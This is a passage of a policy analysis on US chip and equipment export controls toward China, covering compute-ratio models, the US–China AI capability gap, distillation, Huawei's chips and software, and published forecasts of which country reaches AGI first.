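IFP then compares how much new compute each country would get in 2026. It assumes that American companies design chips equal to 6.89 million B300s and that buyers in the United States get three-quarters of whatever doesn't go to China. Chinese designers add 167,000 B300-equivalents of their own. The calculation for each case is:

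> US advantage = US purchases ÷ (Chinese production + American chips that reach China)

The result also depends on whether suppliers can make extra chips for China or have to take them from other customers.

| Case | American chips that reach China | US advantage if supply can expand | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | 31 times | 31 times |
| Ban with smuggling | 4% of all American designers' planned output | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
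| Conservative sales | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Baseline sales | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Aggressive sales | 45% of all American designers' planned output | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

(In the aggressive case with expanding supply, IFP's text puts planned output sold to China at 31%, but its result of 1.6 requires 45%.)

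The 26% in the conservative case is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 45% in the baseline comes from 2024, when China was stockpiling chipmaking equipment and several foreign toolmakers earned well over 40% of their revenue there. The aggressive cases are much less likely, because companies such as Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their own chips, would have to start selling them to China or build large data centres there.

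If 4% of American chip designers' output were smuggled into China, it would provide more compute than China's own factories and cut the American advantage in compute from 31 times to about 12 times. Better enforcement could therefore reduce China's compute more than many new restrictions on legal sales would.

The 31-times figure also depends heavily on how many chips China makes. Epoch AI's 2026 forecast for Huawei is about 60% higher than the one IFP used. Raising all Chinese production by 60% would reduce the advantage under a perfect ban from 31 times to about 19. In the baseline sales case, the advantage would fall only from 2.4 times to 2.3, because imports would provide most of China's new compute.

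These ratios cover a single year's chips, so they exaggerate the difference between the two countries' total compute. IFP estimates that the US now has about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China. The model also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It holds Chinese production constant however many chips Nvidia sells, an assumption that supporters of sales dispute.

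IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) applies the same method to Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip. The H200 provides less compute for the money than the B30A, and an H200 training cluster would cost about 50% more than an equally fast B300 cluster. IFP assumes that Chinese buyers would spend as much as in the B30A cases, get only 70% as much compute for it, and also receive up to $15 billion in subsidies. Without limits on quantity, the American advantage falls to between 1.3 times (1.2 in the study's summary) and 4.0 times. It falls only to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American developers also make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support and H200s do not.

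In the fixed-supply cases, every chip for China means fewer for everyone else, because the H200 and the Blackwell use much of the same memory, packaging and factory capacity. The January 2026 rule addresses this risk with a condition about factory capacity, but that condition doesn't mention memory, which is also scarce.

### Letting China buy foreign HBM

The United States could also loosen the rules on HBM, as Beijing asked it to do in the 2025 trade talks. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM for every logic die, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000.

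Five million 910Cs would provide about as much computing power as 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. No other change to the export controls would increase the supply of Chinese-designed chips as much. But the estimate depends on two assumptions that may not be true.

SMIC's chip output would depend on how many wafers it had. Nikkei's sources said China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month. If the total were 20,000 and phones took 8,000, the remaining 12,000 a month would supply between 1 and 2 million 910Cs a year, depending on whether 18% or 35% of the dies worked.

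Foreign suppliers would also need enough memory to sell. At 128 gigabytes each, 5 million 910Cs would need 640 million gigabytes. IFP cites a forecast that global HBM shipments will total 30 billion gigabits (3.75 billion gigabytes) in 2026, so Huawei would need about a sixth of the world's supply. Samsung had spare HBM to sell to China in 2024 because Western chip designers weren't buying it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would now have to divert memory from customers such as Nvidia or build more capacity.

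The baseline of 300,000 is also too low, since Huawei found more memory than Patel and colleagues expected. Lifting the controls would still increase Huawei's output quickly, perhaps within months, because it could combine imported memory stacks with logic dies it already had. A gain of 1 or 2 million chips in the first year is more plausible than one of nearly 5 million.

### How soon each control takes effect

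A ban on finished chips stops new purchases almost immediately but doesn't affect chips already in China. IFP finds that developers have typically trained leading models on each recent generation of chips for about four years, so China could still make good use of chips it bought in 2025 after a ban in 2027. The AI Overwatch Act would change even less at first, because China can't legally buy Blackwells now. It would mainly prevent the Trump administration from allowing sales of them before about mid-2028.

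Controls on rented compute can take away capacity that Chinese developers already use. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of their compute at the end of 2025 was in data centres abroad. A cloud company can end a customer's access in a day. The amount China loses will depend on what officials count as "significant", how many licences they grant and whether Chinese customers can conceal their identity by renting through other companies. The chips stay in the data centre, so a later administration could restore access just as quickly.

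HBM controls take longer to work because manufacturers can stockpile memory. Huawei made more Ascend chips in 2025, the first full year of the controls, than in 2024, largely because it had bought so much memory beforehand. Tighter controls could work sooner, because the stockpile is nearly gone and China depends on smugglers and CXMT for memory.

The United States could make smuggling harder by requiring HBM makers to check their customers more thoroughly, as IFP proposes. Slowing CXMT is more difficult. Patel and colleagues think well-aimed restrictions on tools could greatly slow CXMT's conversion of ordinary memory lines to HBM, and they want the United States to put the company on the Entity List. But other Chinese firms can do the stacking, so the controls would have to cover the whole country. CXMT's stockpile of tools would also delay the effect of any new restrictions.

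Equipment bans take the longest to affect China's compute, because a lithography machine works for many years after delivery and China probably already has enough machines to meet the production forecasts for 2027. A ban would mostly prevent the expansion needed for much higher output around 2030.

The 150 days that MATCH gives allies could make the delay longer. If the bill becomes law at the end of December, the period would end around the end of May 2027, and Chinese factories would have a strong reason to order machines before then. ASML makes about 130 immersion DUV machines a year, or roughly 53 in 150 days. Other customers would want most of those, but if Chinese factories got even 20, that would be more than Chinese toolmakers plan to make in 2026 and as many as they plan to make in 2027.

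Allies might also refuse to cooperate. The Dutch government is resisting the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often adopted matching controls six months late or not at all.

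A servicing ban would act sooner than a sales ban because it would affect machines already in Chinese factories. Without spare parts and regular maintenance, these machines would break down and production would suffer. Earlier versions of MATCH would have banned servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement that ASML get American permission. Much of the bill's effect before 2030 may therefore depend on how often officials grant that permission.

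### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that export controls help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor from the Chinese market. A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's. Its engineers learn Huawei's software, report its faults and adapt their models to run on it. Huawei earns money to spend on better designs and factories, and the Chinese government has a stronger reason to subsidise them. In time China no longer needs American chips and starts exporting its own. On this view, if Nvidia could sell freely in China, it would keep those customers and their money would fund American research instead.

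David Sacks used similar reasoning to support H200 sales, and ASML applies it to chipmaking machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said MATCH would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year.

Huang and Dassen both work for companies that would gain from looser rules. The American AI developer Anthropic, which calls the controls "incredibly successful", competes with Chinese developers and gains from tighter rules.

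Critics reply that Beijing's campaign for self-sufficiency began before the controls did. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year, while the main American controls on Huawei date from 2019 and those on AI chips from 2022. Patel and colleagues think China wants to control every part of its AI supply, from silicon to finished models, whatever the United States does. IFP adds that Beijing can create a protected market without American controls, by telling companies to buy Chinese chips or by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure, as it did with Micron's memory in 2023.

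The controls may still have made a difference despite the early start. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose sharply between 2022 and 2024, probably in part because it had lost access to TSMC.

A stronger reply is that Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers. IFP argues that American sales would therefore add to China's compute and replace very little Chinese production. In 2026, Huawei struggled to meet demand even within China and raised its prices, which supports this argument. More customers can't increase Huawei's output while it lacks the memory to finish the chips.

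More money could still help Huawei and its suppliers solve that problem over several years, so the reply is strongest for the near term. Chinese developers would also have less reason to move their software to Huawei's Ascend chips if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. That could leave Huawei with fewer loyal customers in 2030, even if it sold every chip it made in 2027.

The self-sufficiency argument is stronger for machines than for chips. A ban would push Chinese chipmakers to use domestic lithography machines, and toolmakers would learn from the problems that came up. But if Chinese DUV machines can't make 7 nm chips commercially until 2033 or later, MATCH could speed up their development by several years and still reduce China's chip production in 2030.

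Beijing has let in fewer American chips than either supporters or opponents of sales expected. Supporters expected Nvidia to take customers from Huawei, but the Chinese government kept most of the H200s out. In 2025 McGuire called China's refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, and IFP expected such restrictions to end soon or shrink. A year later, China had accepted very few of those better chips. It may still be waiting for Blackwells, but if it mainly wants to protect Huawei's market, US export policy will have little effect on how many customers Huawei has.

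Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the argument:

- Prices and unsold stock. If demand limits Huawei, its prices should fall and chips should pile up whenever Nvidia sells more in China. If supply limits it, Huawei should keep selling everything it makes.

- Spending on factories. Nvidia was selling H20s to China in 2024, the year in which Huawei spent $7.3 billion on equipment. That counts against the idea that sales discourage investment, though Huawei might have spent even more without the competition. A fall in its spending after a large and lasting increase in Nvidia's sales would be good evidence for Huang.

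- Factories with and without ASML machines. Dassen's prediction would look right if the factories that lost access adopted Chinese lithography sooner and their yields then caught up. If they stopped expanding instead, equipment controls would be working as intended.

- Software. Huang's case would be stronger if Chinese developers moved their training to Ascends after losing access to Nvidia's chips and stayed there when access returned.

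Only the evidence on prices is clear so far, and it supports IFP. The evidence on machines will take years to arrive.

### Policy cases for 2027 and 2030

The table below shows how each policy, if it took effect at the start of 2027, would change the compute that Chinese developers add in a year, measured in H100-equivalents. Under current rules, Chinese designers might add roughly 1 to 1.5 million in 2027. The baseline for 2030 is Epoch AI's optimistic case, in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million. If Huawei makes fewer, tighter controls will also remove less compute.

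"Published" means the number comes from a published model or scenario, in some cases one for 2026. Some of these numbers needed converting to H100s, with each B300 counted as 2.5 H100s based on 8-bit speed. "Calculated" means the number combines published figures with a further assumption, and "judgement" means no model supports the cell.

The calculation for HBM tools assumes that controls hold Chinese HBM production at the level Epoch AI expects for the end of 2028. The calculation for MATCH assumes that SMIC can allocate only 30,000 wafers a month to Ascend chips in 2030, while Epoch AI's optimistic case would need about 80,000. The two losses can't be added together, because chip production is limited by whichever is scarcer, HBM or wafers.

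| Policy | Change in 2027 | Change in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 sales with no American limit, and Beijing allows them | +3 to 4.5 million (published: McGuire) | Little change, since the H200 will be obsolete (judgement) |
| Sales of B30A-class chips, and Beijing allows them | +2.8 to 7.8 million (published: IFP, for 2026) | About +25 million if China buys 26% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028 (calculated) |
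| Foreign HBM allowed | +3.7 million (published: Patel and colleagues, for 2026), or only +0.6 million if SMIC has few wafers (calculated) | Up, but SMIC's capacity limits the gain (judgement) |
| November 2026 rule fully enforced, compared with no rule | One-time loss of up to 1 million in rented compute (calculated from ChinaTalk's estimate) | Down further, as China misses later growth in rentals (judgement) |
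| AI Overwatch Act | No direct change from the Blackwell ban (judgement) | None from the ban unless Congress extends it (judgement) |
| Tighter controls on HBM tools across China | Slightly down (judgement) | −10 to −15 million (calculated) |
| MATCH Act, with allied cooperation | Close to zero (judgement) | −6 to −12 million (calculated) |

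## What Chinese developers have achieved with less compute

At the end of 2025, Chinese developers had access to about a seventh of the world's AI compute, including what they rented abroad. If progress depended only on compute, their best models should have been more than a year behind the best American ones, but by most measurements they were four to eight months behind.

### The measured gap

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines the results of many tests, or benchmarks, into one score for each AI model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. In its usual form:

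> expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The method can compare models that took different tests, and it gives a hard test more weight than an easy one that every model passes. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

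Analysts measure the gap by how many months earlier an American model reached the best Chinese score. On this measure, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. American developers built every model that held the top score in that period.

The most detailed estimate from 2026 is for Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), uses early test results to calculate an ECI score of 155.5 (90% confidence interval: 154 to 158). That score falls between those of two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months before K3.

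CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, applies a similar method to its own tests. In April 2026, it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

| Chinese models | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, 2023 to 2025 | ECI (Epoch AI) | 7 on average |
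| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | about 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Preliminary ECI (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The last row is much lower because coding and agentic tasks, where K3 is strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI is a better guide to general ability.

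News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a gap of 6% in June, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (孙, 2026), an October article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3%. These figures are compatible with a gap of several months. K3's ECI score was only 3% below the 160 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but American models had passed K3's level about five months earlier.

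Measuring the gap just after a Chinese model comes out also shows it at its smallest. The gap then grows by a month every month until a Chinese developer releases a better model. If nobody in China had improved on K3, its five-month gap in July would have grown to about ten months by early December.

Recent articles forecast that the gap will widen. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and blamed export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on copying from American models. The state-run Global Times relayed a similar CNBC forecast that runs through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst, told the paper that the gap "could persist for quite some time", according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic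 alternatives*.

### Unreleased models and tuning to benchmarks

Public tests don't cover unreleased models. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had been able to use it, or an earlier version, since 24 February. The company didn't release Fable 5, which scores about the same, to the public until June. Someone comparing only public models would therefore have dated this level of capability more than three months too late. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, perhaps a month longer.

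Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and there is good evidence that this inflates the scores of some Chinese models. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a private programming test that developers can't have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two tests involve different work, so tuning may not fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench. Still, the PortBench results make Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 almost matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at coding look much weaker.

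Kimi K3's results are just as uneven. It was the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of front-end code based on human preferences, scoring 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best recent models at hacking tasks. Moonshot's own announcement covered 35 benchmarks, none of them on hacking or advanced mathematics.

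Both kinds of bias make Chinese models look closer than they are, so a true gap of six months to a year in mid-2026 is more plausible than the four or five months that K3's score suggests.

### Converting a compute deficit into a delay

Suppose the compute in the largest American training run grows by a factor of g each year, and the largest Chinese run always has 1/R as much. The American run was the size of today's Chinese run L years ago, where g^L = R. Taking logarithms gives:

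> lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

McGuire reports a growth rate of 4.2, which makes ln(g) 1.435. At that rate, a tenfold deficit equals 1.6 years of growth and a 25-fold deficit equals 2.2 years. Because the relationship is logarithmic, a deficit two and a half times as large adds only about eight months.

This version assumes that methods for using compute don't improve. If better methods multiply the value of each unit of compute by *a* every year, and both countries adopt them at the same time, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* × *a* per year and the lag shrinks to ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g* × *a*). The last column below assumes *a* is 3.

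| American advantage in compute | Where the ratio comes from | Lag from compute alone | Lag if methods also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Illustration | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | IFP's estimate of total AI supercomputing capacity | 13 months | 8 months |
| 7 times | Epoch AI's estimate of the chips located in each country | 16 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | Illustration | 19 months | 11 months |
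| 25 times | Nvidia's 2026 output compared with Huawei's | 27 months | 15 months |

K3 implies a roughly threefold gain in compute efficiency. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ for K3's initial training. Eleven months after GPT-5, Moonshot got a higher ECI score with little more than a third of the compute. Both estimates are rough, and Moonshot may have had help from American models.

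Without better methods, a measured gap of five to eight months would mean American developers had only about 1.8 to 2.6 times as much compute as Chinese developers. Estimates of the real ratio are far higher, so the simple formula exaggerates the delay.

The formula is even less accurate for individual models. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, or nearly 120 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. The formula gives a lag of more than three years for that ratio, but Moonshot's model came out four months after Grok 4 and scored only 2.4 points lower. Compute doesn't determine the order among American developers either, since GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth as much.

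### Why the gap is smaller than the formula suggests

The most important reason is that the 25-fold ratio leaves out foreign chips, which provided about two-thirds of Chinese developers' compute at the end of 2025. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. With a five- to sevenfold ratio and shared improvements in methods, the formula gives a gap of eight or nine months, already close to the measured one.

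A national total is also a poor guide to what one project can do. At 30% of peak speed, about 9,000 H100s could complete K3's estimated initial training in 50 days. Those chips would be a third of one per cent of the compute Chinese developers could use at the end of 2025. Cunningham says the final run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, but even five times as much is a small part of the total. A country with far less compute can therefore stay close if a few of its developers get enough chips.

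Domestic chips are harder to gather in one place. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips is about 1% of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other designers use different software, number formats and networks, so a developer can't easily combine them in one training run. Developers can still use the smaller brands' chips to run experiments and answer users' questions, which leaves Huawei's Ascend chips free for training.

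Chinese developers have also designed their models to need less computation. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Training computation depends mainly on the parameters in use, so K3 needs about 96% less than if it used all of them. American developers use such designs too, though Chinese developers may have adopted them more aggressively because they are short of compute. Efficiency alone can't reduce the gap if the leaders are equally efficient.

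Copying reduces the compute a developer needs, because a developer that reads how someone else solved a problem can skip most of the failed attempts. If experiments take four-fifths of a project's compute and published results let a follower skip half of them, the project needs 40% less compute. Chinese companies also learn from one another, because many of them publish their models and describe how they built them.

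### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can also use the strong model to grade answers from the model it is training. Either way, it gets good training material without first building a model that could produce it.

Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such activity to Chinese developers, but nobody has measured how much it helps them. scaling01 looked for signs of it in the speed of progress, and found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. This is weak evidence, as scaling01 acknowledges. Catching up is easier than leading, developers can train directly for the skills in the index, and scaling01 selected China's two fastest-improving companies for the comparison.

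The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's score is exactly on the Chinese trend line, so it needs no special explanation. He still calls distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story", though nothing close to all of it. This seems the fairest reading, because copying a model's answers can't replace the skill needed to design a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters and keep its training stable.

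American politicians are considering ways to stop distillation, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). American companies can also limit it by keeping their best models private, so that Chinese developers can't prompt them. If distillation has contributed a lot to Chinese models, the gap with American models should widen as these limits take effect, even if China's chip supply doesn't change.

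### Training on Chinese chips

The first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024. Huawei has trained its Pangu models on its Ascend chips, using about 6,000 of them in one run. The more recent cases are larger, but the evidence for them varies in strength.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI doesn't say what went wrong, and its account isn't a published statement from either company. The account is consistent with what developers say about Huawei's software.

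DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026. The company said it had optimised the model for Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but neither said which part. The part matters because initial training, or pre-training, needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly without failing. Much of the later work is reinforcement learning, and separate groups of chips can do most of that independently.

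The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from the delivery company Meituan. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Meituan didn't name the chips, but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham infers that they were Huawei's 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar.

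The claim is arithmetically sound. A common rule puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens:

> 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

A 910B can perform 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 50,000 of them ran without interruptions at 30% of that speed, the share Huawei reported for its Pangu run, they would need about 21 days. If failures and restarts took up 40% of the time, they would need 34 days.

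Meituan says the run finished without engineers having to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. But it hasn't published how long the run took, how often chips failed or what share of their maximum speed it used, and no outsider has confirmed its account. LongCat is also well below the frontier, scoring close to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in independent tests. Meituan has probably shown that a Chinese developer can complete a very large run on domestic chips, which DeepSeek didn't manage with R2, but it hasn't shown that this can be done efficiently.

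In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript leaked online. In it he says DeepSeek has been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. The transcript is probably genuine, since Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused a funding round after the leak and that Liang was frustrated that confidential discussions had become public. But Liang had reasons to sound confident in front of investors, and the published transcript may contain errors.

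Cunningham's estimates show that the four-to-one ratio depends on the work:

| Comparison | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Answering users | about 3 |
| Peak arithmetic speed | about 5 |
| Large training runs | 8 to 10 |

Liang's ratio is reasonable for running models, and 16,000 Ascends could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current traffic from paying customers. But they would be a weak training cluster, and by Cunningham's figures would need about five months to repeat K3's initial training.

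The last row also means that H100-equivalents, which are based on peak speed, overstate how useful Huawei's chips are for training. If an Ascend is only half to two-thirds as useful for training as its peak speed suggests, Huawei's 2026 output is worth about 2% of Nvidia's for training, rather than nearly 4%.

Cunningham calculates that a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year to create a model like K3 mostly on domestic hardware. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI forecasts for 2026 would be enough for three to six such projects if nobody used them for anything else. But if training compute keeps growing 4.2 times a year, a comparable project a year later would need 210,000 to 420,000 of the same chips. Domestic production could then support one leading developer at most, unless Huawei's output or efficiency improved quickly. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear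 to use Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

### CANN and CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. It includes compilers, which turn a developer's code into instructions for the chip, and fast, ready-made routines for common calculations. It also helps divide work among chips and move data between them. Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2007, and most AI developers learned their trade using it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger.

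According to Blablová and Rahman, developers have described CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. They also have to adapt code written for CUDA before it will run on an Ascend. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help with this, but it can't easily do that for thousands of smaller customers.

DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The Ascend 910C can't process this format directly, so DeepSeek has had to convert finished models to whole numbers before running them on that chip. The Ascend 950 supports the format, which removes one obstacle to training on it.

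Scarcity could help close the software gap, as Huang argues. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because leading AI developers pushed its chips to their limits and reported what went wrong. Chinese developers who have to use Ascends could do the same for Huawei and show it what its next chips need. Epoch AI adds that Chinese developers may share more with Huawei than closed American companies share with Nvidia, because many already publish their work.

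Meituan's LongCat is an early example. The company split the training work in six ways to suit weaker chips with little memory, and says its network layout made pre-training about 30% faster. Huawei reports cutting daily training failures by 70% and raising utilisation by half, but without starting figures, these numbers don't show how close it is to Nvidia.

AI may speed this up. According to scaling01, K3 is among the best models at writing the low-level routines that make AI calculations fast on a graphics chip. If such models become equally good at writing for CANN, Huawei's customers will need fewer specialists. But better software can't raise a chip's maximum speed. Even if CANN became as good as CUDA, a GB300 would still be about five times as fast as a 950DT.

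### Keeping up and arriving first

A developer that is behind knows that a result is possible, can often read how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. These savings shrink as it catches up, and a Chinese developer in the lead would have to run its own failed experiments. Staying six months behind for years is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers could build AGI soon after an American company, but much weaker evidence that they could build it first.

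Trends so far don't suggest that Chinese developers will overtake American ones. scaling01 fitted lines to each country's best ECI scores, and the lines never cross. Z.ai gained about 16 points a year and Moonshot 14, compared with 14 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic (18 without Mythos Preview). The Chinese line reaches Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it. The lines do cross on the Artificial Analysis index, in late 2027, but that index has a maximum score, which makes it easier for a follower to catch up.

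The record also comes from years when Chinese developers could get many foreign chips. They trained the models of mid-2026 before the November rule on rented compute, so those models aren't evidence of how well the developers would do with mostly domestic hardware. Under the rough conversion from compute to lag, each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds about six months to the lag, or three if methods keep improving threefold a year.

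Benchmark scores also don't show how many copies of a model a developer has enough compute to run. Two countries could have equally good models while one runs ten times as many copies. So far, the number of copies has mostly affected how many customers a company can serve, but it could also affect the pace of research once AI systems do much of that work.

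## Forecasts of whether the United States or China reaches AGI first

Hardly anyone has published a probability that China will reach AGI before the United States, and no published forecast shows how that probability would change if China made more chips. Forecasters have usually answered related questions, such as which company will build AGI or how many months Chinese models will lag behind American ones. Most favour the United States.

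### Forecasts that give odds

In January 2026 Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders in the next three to five years at "below 20 percent" and called even 20% very optimistic, according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

Lin's reason was that he thought American computing resources were 10 to 100 times larger than Chinese ones, according to OODA Loop's *China AI has less than 20% chance to exceed US*, which quotes the *South China Morning Post*. That range is too high for the two countries as a whole, since customs records suggest that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. It fits individual companies better. AI Futures Project estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025 and DeepSeek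 barely 1%.

Reports also differ on what Lin was predicting. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) says he meant overtaking through "fundamental breakthroughs". Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026), published after he left Alibaba, describes a 20% chance of China producing a world-leading AI company. Neither version is about AGI, and a Chinese company could take the lead in 2028 and lose it before anyone builds AGI.

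On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the 61 forecasters who answered *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. The remaining 26% covers everyone else, including American companies such as xAI and Meta, so the forecasts imply that China's chance is at most 26% and presumably much lower. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that a government project, American or Chinese, would develop AGI first.

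On Manifold, where people bet play money, a small market titled *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* had the United States at 38% and China at 22% in November 2025. It pays out on the first country or bloc whose economy grows at an annual rate of more than 30% for at least a quarter. China could meet that condition first without reaching AGI first, if it had AI like America's and faster factories. Another Manifold market, *Will China or the US announce AGI*, pays out if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so its price doesn't indicate which country is likely to be first.

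Some forecasts are worded too loosely to use. *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 70% to the claim that the United States is "much more likely" to create transformative AI before China. A reader pointed out that this is a probability about a probability. Someone who accepts it could give China a 10% chance or a 25% chance. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts more clearly that a Chinese developer will top a major leaderboard, but American companies regularly overtake one another on leaderboards without reaching AGI.

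The closest thing to a conditional forecast is a Metaculus (2023) question, closed at the end of 2025, about how the date of a weak form of AGI would depend on whether China had a leading AI developer before 2026. The question didn't cover who would build the system or with which chips.

### The AI Futures Project's case for an American lead

*AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and 2028, with China three to six months behind the United States throughout. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the group responded with an essay, *Why America Wins*. The essay estimates that the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expects these shares to hold through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese production.

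The lag is shorter than a fivefold advantage might suggest because the scenario assumes that China concentrates its compute. Starting in 2026, Beijing puts two-thirds of the country's AI chips, or 10% of the world's total, into one national project. American compute stays divided among rival companies, the largest of which has 15% to 20% of the world's total, or only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

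The 15% estimate has proved close to the share of compute that Chinese developers can use, which was about 14% at the end of 2025 according to ChinaTalk's figures. Chinese companies legally own a much smaller share, just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips.

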